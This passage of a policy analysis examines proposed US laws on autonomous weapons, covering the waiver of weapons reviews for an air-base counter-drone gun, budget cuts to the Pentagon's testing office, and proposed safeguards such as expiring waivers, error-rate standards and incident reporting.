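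On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that negotiators had drawn from both chambers' versions. The bill was not yet law at that date. The negotiators could change or drop what each chamber had proposed, so the provisions from the summer show what lawmakers wanted and may differ from what they enact. The bill's table of contents lists a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and another on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, so lawmakers evidently expect more guns like the one at the air base.

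### Cuts to the testing office

Any of these laws would depend on people who can test weapons. Under the Coons–Reed bill, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This duty would apply no matter how the department buys the weapon or whether the Director's office already oversees it. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress decides the final sum.

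Even if the bill failed, an office with a third of its former budget would probably order fewer tests of modified weapons and place fewer urgent purchases under its oversight. This would not require a waiver, and Congress would receive no notice under section 130g.

A smaller office could also make urgent exceptions more common. If test plans wait longer for approval, more commanders will truthfully say that they cannot wait. The department could then cite the growing number of urgent cases as proof that testing is too slow.

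An outside office is most valuable when a military service has dismissed a fault as a training problem, as evaluators commonly did with Patriot. But it can also add meetings and paperwork without making a weapon safer, and the services carry out most tests themselves. If they received the money and hired more testers, total testing could rise, though they would be checking weapons that they want to field.

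The office's yearly reports are also one of the few public sources on how often weapons fall short. The negotiated defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", which suggests that some lawmakers want to protect that source.

### Proposed safeguards

The simplest change to paragraph 4.2 would be to make every waiver lapse after a fixed period unless the Deputy Secretary renews it. Suppose the drone attacks on the base stop, and each month there is a one in five chance that someone reconsiders the waiver. Without an end date, the waiver would stay in force for an average of five months after the attacks stopped. A 30-day waiver would last at most another month, provided officials did not renew it automatically.

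Permission could run out during an attack, but early renewal would prevent that. The renewal request is also a good time to ask what the crew has learned. If the request repeats the original arguments and includes no new test results, the army has probably stopped testing. The three-year period in the Coons–Reed bill is reasonable for a weapon that has passed a full review, but far too long for one that has skipped it.

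Slotkin's requirement that a weapon make no more errors than a trained person could also apply to waivers of review. The error rate is the right thing to test, but it depends on conditions. In early tests, Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and Just Security notes that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. A weapon could beat people in clear weather and do much worse in winter. The Secretary would need test results from the place where the weapon will be used, and these are usually missing in an urgent case.

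ARI proposes that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. That is too short to check a doubtful engagement, though it may be enough to stop one that is plainly wrong. ARI would also let operational commanders waive the rule and would exclude time-critical defences, so the rule might not apply to the air-base gun at all. A commander's waiver is much easier to obtain than one from the Deputy Secretary.

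Wood and Hamilton would reduce the need for exceptions by starting the review sooner. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that the companies can consult them while designing a weapon. They argue that a review that begins only when the weapon is ready comes too late to keep up with the technology, and that any fault it finds forces engineers to redo every version built on top of it. Wood and Hamilton stress that companies could ignore the advice and that the scheme would add no new layer of oversight.

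That makes the proposal cheap and easy to accept, but it also limits what the advisers can prevent. An adviser who works beside the engineers for two years may come to share their hopes for the product, so somebody else should still make the final decision. The proposal also concentrates on development. A company adviser would not be at the base when the commander thought of a new use for the gun, though a good one might have asked the engineers years earlier what would happen if someone used it against a drone.

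Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security. It would also require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Naming a commander takes no time, which is an advantage in urgent cases. But it could be unfair, because a commander who has to use a weapon that others failed to test should not carry all the blame for its faults. And if investigators stop at the commander, they will not find out why nobody ran the tests.

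Review after use depends on what units report to the incident repository. Units may hesitate to report a near miss if they expect to lose a weapon that protects them, so the department would have to make reporting routine and avoid punishing honest reports. The repository also needs to record how many friendly aircraft each weapon tracked, because an error rate can't be calculated from near misses alone. Just Security points out that few of the bills specifically require monitoring or reporting of civilian harm. A round that missed a drone and hit a house might therefore be recorded as a successful test of the software, or not recorded at all.

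Section 1045 of the committee's draft defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), concerns quarterly reports on drone flights over military bases and other sensitive sites. Such reports would help Congress judge whether an emergency is still going on. If drone flights over a base had stopped two quarters ago, for example, the committees could ask the Deputy Secretary why its waiver was still in force.
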